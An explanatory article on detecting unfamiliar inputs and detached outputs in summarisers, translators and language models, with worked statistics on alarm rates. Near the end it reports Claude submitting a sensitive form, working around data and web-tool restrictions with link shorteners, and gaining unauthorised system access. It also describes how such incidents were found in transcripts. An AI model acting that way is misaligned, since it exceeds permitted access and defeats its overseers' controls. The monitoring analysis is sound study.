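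$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu), \qquad \text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

Here $\text{MD}_0$ is the distance from the background collection. A positive relative distance (RMD) suggests that the input looks more like general web text than like the training data.

For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and the training and background embeddings both have a mean of zero. The training embeddings have a standard deviation of 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, while the background has 3 in both. Inputs at (9, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a distance of 9 from the training data. Their distances from the background are 9 and 1, so their relative distances are 0 and 8. The second input has the larger relative distance because it is unusual only compared with the training data, while the first is just as unusual compared with the background.

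Ren and colleagues also calculated a relative distance for the output, using the decoder's final lists of numbers.

### Familiarity, confidence and quality

They tested the detector on a summariser that they had fine-tuned on BBC news articles. It distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.83 using the input and 0.96 using the output. Perplexity, which is high when a model's confidence is low, scored 0.42, so the summariser was slightly more confident on the unfamiliar articles than on the familiar ones.

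A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". It could accompany almost any illustrated article, so the model may have given it a high probability. Ren and colleagues suggest that the output distance worked better for summaries because bad summaries look very different from human ones. If so, the output distance detects some detachment from the input as well as unfamiliarity.

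They also trained an English–French translator and tested the same scores on it. The table gives the AUROC of the input distance and of perplexity, and the translation quality measured by BLEURT, an automatic score from 0 to 1. Translations of familiar text had a BLEURT score of 0.67.

| Text | Input distance | Perplexity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| News from 2014 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
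| Medical | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| IT | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Reddit comments | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Subtitles | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Koran | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The detector was right not to raise an alarm on law, although the usual way of scoring these tests counts this as a failure. The translator did better on law than on anything else, and law shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set. The text came from a different collection, but it was not very unfamiliar to the model.

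The detector scored the 2014 news as fairly unfamiliar, although its translations were better than those of familiar text. An alarm would have correctly flagged the input as unfamiliar, but it would have been misleading as a sign of poor translation.

### Deciding when to withhold an output

Ren and colleagues then tested which score best predicts quality, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Among BBC articles, the input distance had a correlation of 0.02 with human ratings of the summaries, compared with 0.26 for perplexity. Across a mixture of BBC articles, other news, Reddit stories and chats, the distance did slightly better than perplexity, at 0.34 against 0.30. The distance therefore mostly separates kinds of text, and perplexity helps to tell good outputs from bad ones within a familiar kind.

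They combined perplexity and distance by adding their percentile ranks. An output with higher perplexity than 90% of the others and a greater distance than 60% of them scores 150. For the mixture, perplexity and output distance together reached 0.42. For translation, perplexity and input distance together reached 0.36, compared with 0.29 for perplexity alone and 0.34 for COMET, which needs a separate model.

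A system can use this score to abstain, by withholding the outputs most likely to be bad. As Ren and colleagues raised the summariser's abstention rate, it withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chats first, and kept nearly all the news summaries until the rate reached about 30%. The translator withheld translations of the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles first, and kept those of legal texts almost to the end.

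To monitor a system, an operator would have to calculate the percentiles from familiar text. If the system ranked only its current outputs against one another, half of them would still fall below the median after the whole stream had shifted.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine scores in a way that also limits false alarms. They first collect scores for prompts that the model answers correctly. For a new prompt, each score $t$ gets a p-value:

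$$q = \frac{1 + \text{number of collected scores at least as high as } t}{1 + \text{number of collected scores}}$$

If 9 of 999 collected scores are at least as high as the new score, the p-value is 0.01. With two scores and a limit of 5% false alarms, the system raises an alarm if the smaller p-value is at most 0.017 or the larger is at most 0.033, ignoring a small safety margin. Li and colleagues combined scores that compare 20 answers to the same prompt, but the method could also combine an unfamiliar-input score with a detachment score.

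The limit holds only while correctly answered prompts continue to score like the collected ones. A shift could break that assumption and raise the false alarm rate. An operator might then notice the shift, but couldn't conclude that the model's answers had become worse.

### Confident copying

Some unfamiliar inputs make a translator more confident without causing detachment. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) trained ten English–German translators that differed only in their random starting points, then gave them French and German sentences. The translators copied the sentences into the output with high confidence. Scores for overall uncertainty were worse than guessing at detecting these inputs, with an AUROC of at most 0.27 for French and 0.41 for German.

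Disagreement among the ten translators worked better. Malinin and Gales measured it by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(y \mid x)}\left[\ln \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x, \theta)}\right]$$

where $\theta$ is one translator and $P(y \mid x)$ is the average over all of them. Suppose there are two translators and two possible outputs. If each translator gives both outputs a probability of 0.5, the score is zero. If one translator gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the averages are still 0.5 but the score is 0.51. On the real sentences, the best version of this score had an AUROC of 0.80 for French and 0.89 for German.

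Ren and colleagues tested a related method on their summariser, averaging perplexity over ten runs with dropout, and found that it did no better than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. They did not measure how much the runs disagreed, so their result is not evidence against using disagreement as a signal.

In speech recognition, ordinary uncertainty was enough to detect unfamiliar input. Malinin and Gales trained recognisers on English audiobooks, and overall uncertainty identified recordings of meetings with an AUROC of 0.98 and French speech almost perfectly. They attribute this to the extra information in audio, which includes the speaker's voice, background noise and recording conditions.

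### Looking at tokens instead of averages

Averaging an input's tokens can hide what is unusual about it. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token inputs. Familiar inputs have tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar ones have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't separate them.

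AP-OOD learns a set of directions $w_j$ and gives more weight to tokens that point along them. In its basic form, its distance is

$$d^2 = \sum_j \left(a_j(Z) - a_j(\tilde{Z})\right)^2, \qquad a_j(Z) = \sum_s \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot z_r}}\; w_j \cdot z_s$$

where $Z$ contains the new input's tokens $z_s$, $\tilde{Z}$ contains the tokens of all the training inputs, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With the direction (1, 1) and $\beta = 1$, the familiar input in the example has an $a$ of 1.93 and the unfamiliar one has 0. With $\beta = 0$ every token counts equally, and AP-OOD with enough directions reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

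Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar inputs. On the summarisation task, AP-OOD missed 4.7% of the shifted inputs, compared with 27.8% for the best other method that needs no examples of unfamiliar text. On translation it missed 70.4%, slightly fewer than the 77.1% missed by perplexity. Translation inputs are single sentences, which give a detector much less text to use than the whole articles in the summarisation task.

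Their perplexity results conflict with the earlier results of Ren and colleagues, although both groups trained the same design of translator on the same public data. Perplexity identified IT text with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.34 for Ren and colleagues, and subtitles with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.36.

Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity works better for translation than for summarisation because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. That can't explain why two translation models differ so much. They may differ because Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps instead of 100,000, which could have made it more confident on unfamiliar text, but neither group tested this. An operator would have to measure how confidence behaves in the model they use.

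Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with large language models. Developers often keep the training data secret, and the data cover so much that unfamiliar examples are hard to find. Training also has several stages, so it is unclear which data should count as familiar. The researchers tested AP-OOD on only one model of this type, a small one with 160 million parameters.

### Detectors for language models

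Two recent methods avoid the need for training data, but neither directly detects unfamiliar input. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two scores from classifiers. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final features $z$ with a list of weights $w_v$ for each token $v$. One of the scores measures how far the features would have to move before another token $c$ overtook the favourite $\hat{c}$:

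$$D(z, c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c)\cdot z + b_{\hat{c}} - b_c\right|}{\|w_{\hat{c}} - w_c\|}$$

where $b$ is each token's fixed bias. If "blue" has weights (1, 0), "grey" has (0, 1) and both biases are zero, features of (3, 1) are at a distance of 1.4 from the boundary. Features of (2, 1.8) also favour "blue", but at a distance of only 0.14. The detector rescales these distances, then averages them over likely alternatives and over all the steps of the answer.

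On commonsense and mathematics questions, this score detected two models' wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. Computing this score increased the time per token by about 2%.

The original classifier score also used the average features of the training data. Liu and colleagues replaced that average with a value calculated from the model's own weights, so the adapted score no longer compares anything with the training data. Their results show that a tool designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can find wrong answers, but they don't show that those answers came from unfamiliar questions.

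Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, tried to predict a model's errors before it answers, using the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its prompt. One measure is surprisal, $-\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$, which is 1 bit for a token with a probability of one half and 10 bits for a probability of about one in a thousand. They trained small classifiers on this and three related measures to predict whether a model would mistake figurative language for literal, or the reverse.

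Their highest scores overstate how well they detect errors. On one set of metaphors, they reached an F1 score of 89% for Llama-3.2-1B, but so did three simpler methods. A classifier that flagged every prompt would also score 89% if the model got about 80% of them wrong, so the figure probably reflects the model's error rate. Qwen2.5-14B made fewer errors, and the simpler methods found none of them. The new measures reached an F1 score of 26%, or 35% when the classifier was also given the words that might be metaphorical.

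Prompt probabilities therefore give some warning of errors. But idioms and metaphors are common in ordinary writing, so these prompts were difficult but not necessarily unfamiliar, and it is still an open question whether the method detects a shift.

### Both kinds of detector on the same shift

No published study appears to have tested a detachment detector and an unfamiliar-input detector on the same shift, with people labelling which outputs were detached. Ren and colleagues come closest. They compared distance with confidence and with quality scores, but judged each detector by whether it identified the collection an input came from or predicted overall quality. Xu and colleagues had people label detached translations of text from outside the usual domain, but did not test a detector of unfamiliar input.

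Indirect evidence suggests that the two detectors would often agree about whole collections. In the speech study by Atwany and colleagues, hallucination rates rose with the distance between a model's average activations on audiobooks and on other recordings. In translation, Yan and colleagues' English–German news translator produced the most suspected detachment on IT text, followed by subtitles, the Koran, medical text and law. Ranking these five by the distances in the table above gives the same order, except that IT and subtitles swap places. This match could be partly luck, because it involves two different translators and only five kinds of text. It also doesn't show that the two detectors would flag the same sentences.

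### What one alarm shows

Suppose 1% of the inputs to a translator come from an unfamiliar kind of text. Suppose also that 35% of its outputs are detached on that text and 2% on familiar text, the rates from the experiment with the medical translator. The detachment detector has the same 90% recall and 5% false alarm rate as in the earlier calculations. For 10,000 inputs, the expected numbers are:

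| | Shifted | Familiar | Share from shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Detached outputs | 35 | 198 | 15% |
| Flagged outputs | 35 | 663 | 5% |

The shifted column has 34.75 flags, which is 90% of the 35 detached outputs plus 5% of the other 65. The familiar column has 663.3, which is 90% of the 198 detached outputs plus 5% of the other 9,702.

If someone reads an output and confirms that it is detached, there is a 15% chance that its input was shifted. If the operator knows only that the detector flagged the output, the chance is 5%. Both are higher than the original 1%, but the input is still much more likely to have been familiar text.

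Reading the flagged outputs is more useful if detachment on familiar text is rarer. If the rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, an output confirmed as detached would have a 78% chance of coming from a shifted input. A flagged output that no one had read would still have only about a 6% chance, because nearly all flags would be false alarms.

A single alarm from a detector of unfamiliar input has the same weakness. If 1% of inputs are shifted and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the others, an alarm from AP-OOD, at its average miss rates, would be correct about 16% of the time in summarisation and 6% in translation.

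### What a change in the alarm rate shows

As calculated earlier, a shift in the whole stream raises this detector's flags from about 7 per 100 outputs to about 35. Without a shift, a batch of 100 outputs would usually have between 2 and 12 flags, so the rate over such a batch is far stronger evidence of a shift than any single alarm.

A partial shift takes more outputs to detect. If 10% of the inputs are shifted, the expected number rises only from 6.7 to 9.5 per 100, which is well within the normal range. Over 1,000 outputs it rises from 67 to 95, while chance alone would rarely take it above 83. If only 1% are shifted, the operator would need about 100,000 outputs, over which the expected number rises from 6,700 to 6,980. Ordinary changes in what users send could easily hide a difference that small.

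These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- The rates of 35% and 2% come from a small translator with narrow training, and the category that the annotator counted was broader than detachment. Other models and shifts will have other rates.
- The 1% share of shifted inputs, the recall and the false alarm rate are illustrative.
- The detector works equally well before and after the shift. Several detectors in earlier experiments did not.
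- Outputs are independent. If one customer uploads 50 similar sentences, the detector may flag all of them for the same reason.
- The operator knows the normal alarm rate, and nothing else has changed it.

When the third assumption fails, the operator can still use the alarm rate to detect a change, but not to estimate how many outputs are detached.

### Four combinations of shift and detachment

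An input can be shifted or familiar, and the output can be detached or not. The two kinds of detector respond differently to the four combinations:

| Combination | Example | Detachment detector | Unfamiliar-input detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, detached | A summariser trained on BBC news writes "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles | Should raise an alarm, though confidence may not reveal it | Usually raises an alarm |
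| Shifted, not detached | An English–German translator copies French sentences | No alarm if it measures dependence on the source | Raises an alarm if it measures disagreement between models |
| Familiar, detached | A translator writes about friendly staff for a sentence from the same collection as its training data | Usually raises an alarm | Probably none |
| Familiar, not detached | A translator handles an ordinary news sentence correctly, or gets one name wrong | No alarm | No alarm |

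Some of the responses are predictions, because Ren and colleagues did not run a detachment detector on the copyright summaries, and Guerreiro and colleagues did not measure how unfamiliar their sentences were. Faults in the software that runs a model belong in the lower half of the table, because the inputs have not changed.

An alarm from both detectors points to the first row, where the operator has the most reason to act. An alarm from the unfamiliar-input detector alone may mean that the model is handling new material well, as with the 2014 news, or that it is failing in a way that still depends on the input. Someone has to read the outputs to find out which.

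A model can fail seriously while still responding to its input. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. A model has to respond to a restriction to work around it, so an input-removal test would probably show strong dependence on the input. The report does not establish whether these situations were unlike those in Claude's training.

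Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents during security tests. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A detector of detached outputs would have found little sign of this hidden change in conditions, because Claude's actions followed from its instructions.

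Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. The first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It worked because the investigators already knew what had changed, so it would not have helped them discover an unknown change. Even with a specific sign to look for, almost all of the 9.2 million transcripts were false alarms for an incident of that severity.

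### How early each signal comes

The detectors also differ in when they can raise an alarm:

| When | Signals |
|---|---|
| Before any output | Distance of the input from the training data, probabilities of the prompt's words |
| From the first tokens | Low probability of the opening words, attention that fails to move around the source |
| When the output is complete | Sequence log-probability, average source contribution, distance of the output, average distance from token boundaries |
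| After further runs | Disagreement among repeated answers, input-removal tests |

The earliest signals are not always the most accurate. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, relative distance worked better on the finished summary than on the article. For translation, it worked about equally well on the source and the output, so waiting for the output gained little. Signals from the first few tokens, such as the difference in attention at the first step, have not been tested on single cases.

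How much the delay matters depends on the use. A translation service can hold each sentence until a detector has checked it. A chatbot that displays words as it writes them can't take them back, and an agent that has submitted a form may be unable to undo the submission. For agents, a check is most useful before each action.

The time within a single output hardly matters for noticing a hidden shift, because the operator has to wait for enough outputs to measure a rate. On the assumptions above, the operator of a service that handles 1,000 requests a day would need about a day to notice a shift in 10% of inputs, and more than three months to notice a shift in 1%.
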